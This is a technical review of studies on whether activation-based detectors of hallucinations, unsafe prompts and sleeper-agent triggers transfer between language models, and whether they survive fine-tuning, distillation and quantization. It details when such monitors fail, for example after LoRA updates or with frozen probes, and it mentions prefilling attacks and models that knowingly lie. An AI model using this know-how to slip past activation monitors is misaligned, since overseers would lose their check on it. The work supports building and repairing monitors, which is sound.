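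Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared token embeddings across different sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They computed the cosine between every pair of embeddings for the same 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated these cosines between models. Most models in the same family had high correlations despite their different widths. The exceptions were Gemma 2 and the larger Llama 3 models, which keep separate embedding tables for input and output. The output tables of those Llama models matched those of the other sizes, but their input tables did not. GPT-2 gives cleaner evidence about independently trained models, because Meta derived the 1B and 3B Llama models from the 8B one by pruning. Larger models in a family also have more layers, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of width.

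When two models have different numbers of layers, there is no natural way to pair their layers. Layer 20 of 32 might correspond to layer 25 of 40, or to no particular layer. Researchers can compare layers at the same relative depth, or they can search all pairs and report the best match, but the search itself raises the score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) generated random activations for two artificial models that had nothing in common. The highest CKA over all pairs of layers was greater with 128 layers per model than with 2, because the search covered 16,384 pairs instead of 4.

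Normalization limits which changes of axes can leave a model's outputs unchanged. Without it, one could stretch the residual stream as well as rotate it and adjust the weights to compensate, so even the angles between activations would be arbitrary. Murphy and Brostow prove that normalization prevents this. A two-dimensional example with RMSNorm, once the gains are absorbed into the weights, shows why. Doubling the first coordinate turns (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (2, 0) and (0, 1), and normalization cancels the change in length. A compensating matrix would therefore have to leave both vectors unchanged, and hence every other vector too. But (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), which points in a new direction even after normalization, so no matrix can compensate for the stretch. Only rotations and uniform rescaling work, and both preserve angles, so the angles between a normalized model's activations are the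 same in every equivalent version of its weights.

This does not explain why two separately trained models would have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow replaced the LayerNorm in a small vision model with a function that squashes each coordinate separately. A rotation still recovered as large a share of what the best linear map could transfer between models as it did with LayerNorm.

Models with different tokenizers split the same text into different tokens. They then produce different numbers of activations for the same prompt, and the last eight tokens, which Tsatsos's probes average over, can cover different stretches of text. Murphy and Brostow avoided the problem by using only words that are a single token in all five of their tokenizers, which were 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words. Their results therefore do not cover text that the tokenizers split differently.

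Models trained on different data can still arrange words in similar ways. Moschella and colleagues compared about 20,000 words in FastText and Word2Vec, two older systems that store one vector per word and were trained on different texts with different algorithms. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01, no better than chance. When the team instead described each word by its cosines to 300 anchor words, the average cosine between the two descriptions rose to 0.86. That number is hard to interpret without a baseline, because lists of mostly positive similarities resemble each other anyway. The overlap between neighbours is more informative, and in the anchor-based descriptions the two systems shared roughly half of each word's ten nearest neighbours. This is far above chance but leaves considerable disagreement. Training data can also determine whether a model represents a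 given property at all, which an average over common words would not reveal.

Comparisons between model families usually change width, depth, tokenizer and training data all at once. Murphy and Brostow compared the late-layer activations of 23 base models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families for 1,456 words. The average CKA between models of different families was 0.76, on a version of the measure that gives unrelated activations an average of 0. Models from different families therefore share much of their geometry, but this comparison does not separate how much each factor contributes to the remaining difference.

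### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They surveyed evidence that networks' representations were becoming more alike over time, and found that larger vision and language models were more similar in which data points they represented as close together. If they are right, the differences between activation spaces should shrink as models improve, even though the coordinates remain arbitrary.

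Gröger and colleagues showed that part of the evidence was an artifact of the similarity measures. In a finite sample, CKA is above 0 even for unrelated activations. For n pairs of independent random vectors that vary equally in all d directions, its expected value is about d/(n + d), which is 0.8 at a width of 4,096 with 1,024 inputs. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but it still rises with width. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, and both differences make them look more alike regardless of what they have learned. Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment between unrelated models has an expected value of k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for k = 10 and 1,024 inputs.

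To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and captions, recomputed the best score over all layers each time, and counted only the part of the real score that exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. They applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The correction lowered linear CKA's correlation with the language models' performance ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest-neighbour alignment stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

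In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA is both more global than neighbour overlap and more sensitive to exact distances. They added a global measure that ignores exact distances. It connects all n inputs with the n − 1 links that have the smallest total length, then counts how many links two models share. All 204 pairs shared significantly more links than chance, and the overlap correlated at 0.968 with neighbour alignment. However, the links always include the one from each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of them are local, and the result is weaker evidence of global agreement than it may seem.

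You and colleagues also measured how well the models agree on distances. They gave each shared neighbour a weight of

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are its distances in the two models after a correction for overall scale. A small τ makes the test strict. At τ = 1 the neighbour score kept 85.6% of its original value, at τ = 0.1 it kept 39.2%, and at τ = 0.01 only 5.8%. The last figure sounds like almost complete disagreement, but at τ = 0.01 a mismatch of 1% already reduces the weight to 0.37. All three figures are about what one would expect if the mismatches followed an exponential distribution with an average of roughly 16%. The distances are clearly not identical, but they are not unrelated either. Since distances in high-dimensional spaces often vary little from one pair to the next, a mismatch of 16% could still hide a good deal of disagreement.

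Other critics object to the evidence or to its interpretation. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) argues that the original protocol depends on methodological choices that later work has largely not examined. The small sample may be one of them, since both Gröger and You reused the same 1,024 images and captions. With so few inputs, a photo of a terrier may have a photo of a horse among its nearest neighbours, and agreement on such neighbours is weak evidence that two models make the same finer distinctions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that similarity depends on the test data as well as the models, so a high score on captions may not carry over to requests for malware. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure is not enough to show that models represent the same reality.

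The hypothesis also has a stronger version. According to *Representing Beauty* (2025), Jha and colleagues translated between the spaces of different embedding models without any paired examples. That would be impossible if the models' geometries were no more alike than chance would produce.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for detectors. Gröger and You asked whether vision and language models grow more alike with scale, but someone moving a detector between two language models needs to know how alike those two already are.

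### Rotating one model's word vectors into another

Murphy and Brostow tested the similarity of models more directly, by using one model's vectors to change another's outputs. They first gave every word a vector inside each model:

1. Choose a layer ℓ and measure how the final activation changes when each coordinate at layer ℓ changes slightly. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian. Its effects on the current and all later positions are added together.
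2. Average the Jacobian over many texts and positions to get one matrix J for the layer. For language models, the team used 256 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia.
3. Take the vector uₜ that the model uses at its output to score word t, and compute vₜ = Jᵀuₜ.

vₜ is approximately the direction at layer ℓ that most increases the score of word t. Murphy and Brostow call the collection of these vectors the model's J-space. A word's J-space vector is the same kind of object as a probe's weight vector, because each turns an activation, or a change in activation, into a number through a dot product.

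The geometry of J-space was similar across the five language-model families. CKA between families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. Some of this similarity comes from the output vectors uₜ, which scored 0.64 on their own. Replacing the trained layers with random ones while keeping the output vectors lowered late-layer CKA to 0.57, so learning in the layers also accounts for part of the similarity. Similarity increased with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

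#### Steering between language models

For the steering test, the team fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to map the vectors of 300 other words from one model to another. They did this for 56 pairs drawn from 17 models. If the widths differ, the rotation acts on a matched subspace of each model. They added each rotated vector to the receiving model's residual stream and recorded the effect on 2,499 other words. Adding the vector for "dog", for example, should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The table gives the correlation between these effects and those of the receiving model's own vector for the same word.

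| Map between the models | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation with each model's directions rescaled | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation achieved 92% of the best linear map's result, and rescaling closed nearly all of the remaining gap. On this test, the language models' activations differ mostly by a rotation and slightly by their scale along particular directions.

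#### Steering between vision and language models

The vision results are weaker than the paper's headline claim of agreement "up to a rotation" might suggest. In the most vivid example, the team showed two dog photos side by side to Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, and added rotated "elephant minus dog" vectors from language models to one half. Across a range of such swaps, the model reported the new object only in that half in 92% of tests. But Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, so this result doesn't show that a model trained on images alone would agree with language models.

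A stricter test used 19 image classifiers that had never processed any text and whose 1,000 classes were labeled only by number. Rotating a word's vector from a language model into a classifier raised the odds of the right class about twentyfold relative to the others. All 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model showed a positive effect in both directions. However, the effect was only 23% as large (in log-odds) as that of the classifier's own vector. From classifier to language model, the figure was 20%. Two-thirds of the effect was shared with closely related classes, so much of what transferred was closer to a general category, such as dogs, than to a particular breed. The best linear map did only slightly better, at 27% and 23%, so no linear map between these J-spaces could close most of the gap. Self-supervised vision models, which have no classes to predict, did not align in J-space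 at all, although their activations did.

#### What the rotation leaves out

These results are compatible with Sweeney's finding that Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B differ by much more than a rotation. Sweeney tried to predict the whole activation, including parts that have little to do with choosing the next word. Murphy and Brostow compared only directions that promote particular words, and their 92% is a share of what a linear map achieves, not of everything the model represents. A detector for lies or dangerous requests may read a direction that no single word captures, and their study did not test such directions. Every successful transfer in the study depended on a map fitted to hundreds or thousands of paired words or class names, whereas a frozen probe is applied without a map.

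## Detectors moved unchanged to an unrelated model

Even if two models' activation spaces have a lot in common, a detector can use what they share only if it reads the right coordinates. The direct test is to run a detector trained on one model on the other, without retraining it, and compare its AUROC on the two models.

### Detectors exchanged between model families

Deng and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B. These models have the same width, so a detector trained on one can run on the others without resizing. Each model generated its own answers to up to 1,000 questions from each of seven benchmarks, which covered factual questions, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. The team trained the detectors on 20% of the answers and tested them on the rest.

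They tried three detectors of wrong answers. MM uses the direction from the average activation of one class of answers to the average of the other. SEP is a probe trained to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when it answers the same question several times. SAPLMA is a small neural network that takes activations as input. All three did well on their source model but fell close to random guessing on the other two. Each model also served as a source, so all three models represent the property in a form these detectors can learn, and the failures therefore come from moving the detectors between models.

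A larger experiment gives more precise figures. The team took eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, trained each detector on two families and tested it on the third. Over all eight targets and seven benchmarks, MM, SEP, SAPLMA and a fourth detector called LapEigvals had average AUROCs between 0.498 and 0.518. Training on several models at once might have pushed the detectors towards something the models share, but for these four it made no practical difference. (The team's own detector, which uses relations between parts of the activations, did much better.)

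When the team kept the same model and tested on a benchmark left out of training, the same four detectors averaged 0.64 to 0.68. Changing the model family therefore lowered their scores far more than changing the benchmark did. Deng and colleagues caution that the two experiments used different training sets, so the comparison supports mismatched activations as the explanation but doesn't prove it.

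Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's output is under its own probabilities, averaged between 0.64 and 0.67 on each of the eight targets without any training. It uses only the target's output probabilities, which don't depend on how the model arranges its coordinates. Perplexity would have been a better choice for a developer than any of the four frozen detectors.

LapEigvals had the lowest average of the four, which is a little surprising because unrelated axes in the residual stream can't explain it. LapEigvals uses attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, and rotating the residual stream leaves those maps unchanged. But the numbering of attention heads is also arbitrary. Reordering the heads in a layer along with their weights doesn't change the output, so head 5 in one model has no particular connection to head 5 in another. A detector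 that depends on specific heads therefore has the same problem as a probe that depends on specific coordinates.

On xLAM, a benchmark of function calls, MM, SEP and SAPLMA each scored slightly above 0.5 on all eight targets (0.505 to 0.540), a pattern the averages don't show. If the axes were unrelated and nothing else carried over, about half of these 24 scores should have fallen below 0.5. The scores are not independent, because the same questions and the same few sets of source models recur, but they suggest that a trace of the signal carries over to the new model, though it is far too weak to be useful in a detector.

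### Two Qwen models of different sizes

Dardini and Calegari (2026), in *ACTMAP*, removed several differences between models before passing the data to a classifier. They convert each answer into a table of fixed size, called an activation map:

1. Record the activations of every layer at every token of the answer. Divide the coordinates into 128 consecutive blocks and average each block. In Qwen3-8B, whose width is 4,096, a block holds 32 coordinates.
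2. Summarize how each block changes over the answer with twelve statistics, such as its average in each quarter of the answer, its last value and its slope.
3. Average neighbouring layers until 32 rows remain, whatever the model's depth.
4. Rescale each of the twelve statistics to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the answer.

Every model then yields 12 × 32 × 128 numbers per answer, and a small neural network uses them to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

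On short factual questions and arithmetic problems, a classifier trained on Qwen3-32B had an average AUROC of 0.868 on new answers from the same model. A classifier moved from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 0.520, and one moved in the other direction had 0.517, although the two models belong to the same family and share a tokenizer. Classifiers trained on two of the three models Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and tested on the third had an average AUROC of 0.510. Changing the data but not the model was again much less harmful. Classifiers trained on TriviaQA had an average AUROC of 0.837 on NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions.

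The activation maps have the same shape in every model, but each column averages a group of the model's native coordinates, so column 5 covers unrelated coordinates in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. In tests on Qwen3-8B alone, shuffling the coordinates before averaging lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.886 to 0.713, which suggests that the classifier depends on how the coordinates are grouped.

The moved classifiers also gave confident scores even though their verdicts were little better than chance, so an operator who looked only at the scores would not have noticed the failure. On its own model, the Qwen3-32B classifier's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 6.5 percentage points. For the classifier moved from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, the average difference was 36.6 points.

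### Separating the obstacles

#### Width

A frozen probe can't run on a model of a different width. *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in robotics. Detectors that predict a robot's imminent failure from its controlling model's internal vectors need retraining for every new architecture.

Padding the shorter vector makes the calculation possible but not meaningful. In a separate test, Deng and colleagues spread each model's coordinates evenly over 8,192 positions and filled the gaps with zeros. Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 coordinates, occupies positions 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Llama-3.2-3B, with 3,072, occupies positions 1, 3, 6, 9, 11, 14 and so on, so a third of its coordinates land where the larger model has only zeros. This test produced the AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 for a classifier on raw hidden states, over five pairs of models, two of them within a family.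 Padding can't fully explain these results, because one of the pairs, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, has equal widths and so occupies the same positions.

In the same five pairs, the models shared between 3% and 11% of each question's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. Padding does not affect this measure, since zeros add nothing to a dot product. The models' activation spaces therefore shared some structure, even though the classifier could not use it. The overlap might have been higher if the models had processed the same text, but each one processed its own answers.

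Even when the two models have equal widths, the detector can fail because their activations differ in scale, their layers do different things, or their axes represent different things. The detector's threshold was also chosen for the source model.

#### Scale and threshold

If the target model's activations are a tenth as large as the source model's but otherwise identical, the detector's scores may never reach the old threshold. Choosing a new threshold fixes this. Neither a uniform change of scale nor a bad threshold affects the AUROC, so neither can explain an AUROC near 0.5.

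Uneven changes of scale are worse. If one coordinate is a hundred times larger in the target than in the source, it can dominate the score even if the probe gives it little weight. Using unlabelled text from the target to put every coordinate on a common scale prevents this, but it does not match the target's coordinates to the source's.

#### Layers

Anyone moving a probe also has to choose which layer of the target model to use it on. At the same relative depth, a probe from layer 20 of 32 would go to layer 22 or 23 in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and to layer 40 in Qwen3-32B, which has 64. But even two models with 32 layers each could perform the same computation at different depths.

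Trying every layer of the target and keeping the best one raises the AUROC by chance, as it does with CKA. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, the AUROC of a useless detector varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of 36 independent attempts would score about 0.59 by luck. Neighbouring layers give similar results, which makes the real effect smaller, but the chosen layer still needs a test on fresh examples. Anyone with enough labelled examples from the target for this search could also use them to train a new probe.

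Mismatched layers probably aren't the main reason for the failures with activation maps. The classifier can use all 32 rows of a map, and erasing any one region lowered its AUROC by at most 0.013 in a test on Qwen3-8B. With the signal spread so widely, a shift of a few layers seems unlikely to reduce an AUROC from 0.87 to 0.52.

#### Axes

The activation maps equalize width, depth and overall scale, and AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the most obvious remaining cause of failure is that the two models' axes are unrelated. But a frozen detector would also score near 0.5 if the target model represented correctness in a way that no linear map could match to the source model.

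Comparing the weight vectors of two probes would test the axes more directly. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reports such a comparison, but it is not usable evidence, because Mitra later found errors in the evaluation code and added a note that the paper's empirical results are not supported. Mitra trained probes on models from four families to detect prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. The paper reports cosines below 0.02 between different models' probes, about the size expected for random directions, which would have fit unrelated axes well.

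### The same text in a different model

In the tests by Deng and Dardini, the target model wrote its own answers, so different kinds of mistakes might explain part of the failure. Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, avoided this problem by taking texts written by other language models and running the same texts through five embedding models, which convert text into vectors.

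Their detector is based on how the vectors change from one token to the next. For each embedding model, they keep the 500 directions along which its vectors vary most. They then fit two rules for predicting the next token's vector, one on correct texts and one on hallucinated texts. The detector classifies a new text by which rule predicts its vectors better.

The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on correct and hallucinated texts, so guessing scores 50%. Each range covers all the models or pairs of models tested.

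| Dataset | Rules used on the model they were fitted to | Rules moved to another model |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (summaries) | 80.1–99.3% | 49.4–63.0% |
| FELM (mixed subjects) | 63.5–68.3% | 50.0–56.8% |
| WikiBio (biographies) | 65.2–69.3% | 50.0–59.7% |

On HaluEval, the average fell from 88.7% to 53.8%. The texts were identical, so the drop can't be due to the models making different mistakes. Wilson and Akrout also chose the best threshold for each combination of models, so a poorly chosen threshold can't explain it either.

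They are surprised that any of the moved rules beat 50%, and suggest that some embedding models represent the development of a text in similar ways. Part of the margin above 50% comes from choosing the best threshold after the fact, which tends to lift even a useless detector above 50%. This matters most on WikiBio, whose test set had only 32 biographies. The HaluEval test set had 8,000 entries, so the best result there, 63.0% for rules moved from Qwen3-Embed to F2LLM, is probably more than luck.

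The detector's axes were 500 directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them, an ordering that does not depend on the native coordinates. If two embedding models differed only by a rotation, these directions would match one to one, except that some could point the opposite way. The detector failed even with this partial correction for rotation, so either the arbitrary signs were enough to ruin it or the embedding models differ by more than a rotation.

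### One fixed model that processes everyone's text

Obeso and colleagues did the reverse, keeping each detector on its own model and changing the source of the text. Together with Wilson and Akrout's result, their small loss makes a fairly clean comparison, although the detectors and tasks differ:

| What changes | Result |
|---|---|
| The text's author, but not the model that supplies the activations | A loss of about 0.02–0.04 AUROC |
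| The model that supplies the activations, but not the text | On HaluEval, a fall from 88.7% to 53.8% balanced accuracy |
| Both | AUROC close to 0.5 |

The small loss is consistent with the failures above, because the detector still reads the model it was trained on. When a Qwen model writes an answer and a detector on Llama checks it, the detector reads only the activations of Llama, the fixed reader model. If someone changed the coordinates of Qwen's residual stream, for example by rotating it, and adjusted the weights to compensate, Qwen would write the same text and the detector would give it the same score.

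Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes mostly capture "model-agnostic features of factuality". This is reasonable if it means features that a model reading a text can detect regardless of the text's source, rather than activation directions that all models share.

#### What a fixed reader can detect

A fixed reader suits properties that a text has regardless of its author, such as whether a citation exists. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the team's training labels by looking up each name, date or citation with a web search, so the labels describe the text and the world rather than the writer's state. Whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack similarly doesn't depend on who wrote it. A company that replaces its main model could keep the old one, or a smaller one, as a reader and continue to use its detectors for such properties.

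All five detectors did better on answers from smaller models than on answers from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state correct facts that a smaller reader hasn't learned and so can't distinguish from inventions. Detectors on larger readers did better on answers from every model, but they also had more trainable weights, which may explain part of the advantage. If missing knowledge is the cause, a fixed reader will become less reliable as the models it monitors improve, even though its detector still fits its coordinates perfectly.

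#### What a fixed reader cannot detect

The fixed reader scores only the text, so two models that write the same text in the same context receive the same score, whatever happened inside them. Suppose two models both write that a drug is safe for children when it is not. One has made a mistake, while the other represents the claim as false and makes it anyway. The fixed reader may recognize that the claim is false, but it cannot tell which model was lying. A detector that reads the writer's own activations might be able to, if the two states differ there in a way it has learned to recognize.

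The same limit applies to anything else that the writer represents but does not express, such as uncertainty about a confidently worded answer. A reader can sometimes infer these things, but only from traces in the text. The limit does not apply when the reader is an exact copy of the writer, because the same tokens in the same context produce the same activations. A detector trained on that model then has the same information as it would during the original generation.

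## Detectors kept after fine-tuning, distillation or quantization

A model's descendants start from its trained weights, so its detector is much more likely to work on them than on an unrelated model. Sweeney found that fine-tuning tends to keep the coordinates these weights already use but can change the values the model stores in them.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied sleeper agents, which are models built to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They detected the trigger with a single direction in activation space. According to Tsatsos, who reviews this work, such directions carried over between sleeper agents with different hidden goals if the agents shared a base model, but not between base models.

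How much the activations change depends on the type of training. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos gave the same prompts to base models and their descendants and compared the activations. For four checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.9998, so their activations had barely changed. For distilled models it was between 0.79 and 0.96, a large enough change that a probe could fail.

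### From base models to distilled and instruction-tuned models

In the main experiment, Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe prompts on four base models and applied them to two successors of each. One successor was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model. The other was the original developer's instruction-tuned chat model. He left each probe's weights, layer and activation-scaling constants unchanged. To prevent a probe from succeeding by recognizing familiar words, he trained it on seven of eight groups of XSTest prompts, tested it on the eighth, and averaged the results over all eight choices of test group.

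| Base model | AUROC on the base model | AUROC on the distilled model | AUROC on the instruction-tuned model | Rotation (distilled / instruction-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 34.9° / 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 35.1° / 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 31.2° / 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 30.5° / 17.1° |

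The changes in AUROC range from −0.011 to +0.027, but 450 prompts are too few to rule out a loss. For the distilled Math model, for example, the data are compatible with a loss of 0.045 or slightly more.

A model's safety direction runs from its average activation on safe prompts to its average activation on unsafe ones, and the rotation is the angle between the two models' safety directions. Outlier dimensions make this angle hard to measure. In the Math model, the cosine between the raw directions varied from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were averaged, so Tsatsos first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. He also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating prompts that begin with "How" from the rest. Distillation rotated most of them about as much as the safety direction, so it does not seem to disturb the representation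 of harm in particular.

The angle of rotation poorly predicted whether a probe would work. The five rotations above 30° had changes of −0.011 to +0.010, and the two smallest rotations had gains of 0.006 and 0.027.

### Why a 35° rotation can cost so little

Let d′ be the distance between the average scores of the harmful and the harmless prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. Suppose both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, in the same units, so

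AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If someone re-sets the threshold so that exactly 1% of harmless prompts exceed it, it lies 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, and the recall is Φ(d′ − 2.33).

As in the earlier example with two coordinates, a rotation by an angle θ shrinks a frozen probe's separation to d′cos θ if the activations scatter equally in all directions and nothing else changes. For a good detector with d′ = 3, the results are:

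| Rotation | Separation | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 35° | 2.46 | 0.96 | 55% |

The AUROC barely changes, partly because the cosine falls slowly at small angles (cos 35° is 0.82) and partly because AUROC changes little near its maximum. The loss matters more at a strict 1% false-positive rate, where the detector misses 45% of harmful prompts instead of 25%. If the threshold isn't reset and the two groups rotate around the point halfway between them, the false-positive rate doubles to 2% and recall falls from 75% to 66%.

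On the distilled models, the frozen probes did better than this calculation predicts. Tsatsos converted each AUROC into a separation and compared the frozen probe with a fresh probe trained on the successor. The frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the fresh probes' separation, while cos θ predicts 82% to 86%. The largest gap was on the Math model, where the fresh probe had an AUROC of 0.881. A pure rotation by 34.9° would reduce that to about 0.83, but the frozen probe scored 0.875. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because it rests on four models. On the instruction-tuned models, the differences went both ways.

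A frozen probe can lose less than cos θ suggests because its score ignores anything at right angles to its weights. Suppose the difference between the unsafe and safe averages is (4, 0) in the base model and (4, 2.8) in the successor, so the angle θ between the two differences is 35°. The average scores of the two groups are still 4 apart on a probe that uses only the first coordinate. If individual prompts have a standard deviation of 1 along the first coordinate and 5 along the second, the second coordinate is mostly noise, and even the best linear probe for the successor would increase the separation only from 4 to 4.04 standard deviations. The frozen probe would keep 99% of the available separation, although cos 35° is 0.82.

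The successors were also slightly easier to probe than their base models. In all eight cases, a fresh probe's AUROC on the successor was 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base probe's AUROC on the base model. A frozen probe can therefore match its base-model score on the successor and still do worse than a fresh probe.

### What the moved probes detect

A probe can transfer to another model without being a good detector. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes clearly beat the best text-only classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.728, but their lead was smaller on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. This second set includes 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The probes transferred here too, with AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840 on the base models and changes of −0.015 to +0.053 on the successors. But the weakest probe, on Llama, barely beat the text classifier's 0.640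 even on the base model.

On the base models, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts at their default threshold. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. The probes therefore partly detect how harmful a prompt sounds. On the distilled models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, although their AUROC had barely changed.

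### Greater losses after LoRA fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much more damage. Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Each probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt. Duan repeated this at six layers and with five random subsets of the training data, then updated the models in up to twelve ways and tested the frozen probes again, which gave 2,520 comparisons. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a big drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

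| Update | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits (bitsandbytes) | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter trained on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

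Quantization rounds the weights but leaves the function the model computes nearly the same. The rounding errors add a small vector e to each activation, which changes the probe's score by w·e, where w is the probe's direction. If e is unrelated to w, only about 1/√d of its length lies along w, where d is the model's width. Qwen2.5-7B has a width of 3,584, so the fraction is about one sixtieth. Fine-tuning, in contrast, changes the activations systematically, sometimes in the part that a probe reads.

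Merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights and not from running the adapter separately. The higher figure for QLoRA is harder to interpret because it covers only an adapter for safety behaviour, while the other LoRA figures average over three adapters, trained for general instructions, safety and the removal of personal information. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from the safety training rather than from QLoRA. The 2,520 comparisons also come from only 21 updated models, and merged and separate adapters caused almost exactly the same failures, so the comparisons are not 2,520 independent pieces of evidence.

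#### Differences between tasks

Big drops affected 57% of the probes for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for XSTest. These rates include the quantized models, where big drops were very rare. On the fine-tuned models alone, the rate must have been at least 82% for personal information and at most 12% for XSTest.

Duan suggests that personal information may lie along directions in which activations vary little, so fine-tuning easily shifts those directions. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the model on text containing personal information, which probably changed the part of the activation that the probe reads.

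Small losses of AUROC again came with larger losses of recall, as in the calculation for d′ = 3. The probes for high-stakes situations started with a median AUROC of 0.983 and lost a median of 0.014, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

Duan could partly predict which probes would fail on an updated model before testing them on it, using facts such as the kind of update, the layer and the geometry of the old activations. The predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.72 for a kind of update left out of the predictor's training data, compared with 0.58 for the best prediction from simple averages. The advantage over simple averages was small for a model left out of the training data.

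### Repairing a probe without labels

When Duan trained fresh probes on the updated models in 42 of the comparisons, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The updated models therefore still represented the property, but along a somewhat different direction. Training a fresh probe requires labelled examples, so Duan also tried a repair that needs none:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the updated one, and record both activations at the probe's layer.
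2. Fit a matrix A so that Ah′ is close to h, where h′ is the updated model's activation for a prompt and h is the old model's activation for the same prompt.
3. For each new prompt, compute h′ in the updated model, multiply it by A, and give the result to the old probe.

The labels are unnecessary because the two activations belong to the same prompt, whatever that prompt is. One matrix serves every probe at its layer. It also adds no cost in use, because

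w·(Ah′) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + b

so the repaired detector is simply a linear probe with the weights Aᵀw. But someone has to run the old model, or have kept its activations, to fit the matrix.

Duan tested the repair in 216 comparisons, of which 111 had lost enough AUROC to need it. All 111 repairs succeeded, meaning they recovered at least half the lost AUROC or raised it back above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the results exceeded it. For personal information, the frozen probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and the repair restored them to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original models. A random rotation made the probes much worse, as did a matrix fitted to mismatched pairs of activations, so the gain came from pairing the activations correctly.

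### Why the two studies disagree

The studies roughly agree on the one set of prompts they share, XSTest. Duan's probes on that set lost a median of 0.005 AUROC across all updates, which is within the range Tsatsos measured. Tsatsos's study has no counterpart to Duan's most fragile task, personal information, so the choice of task probably explains much of the difference between the studies.

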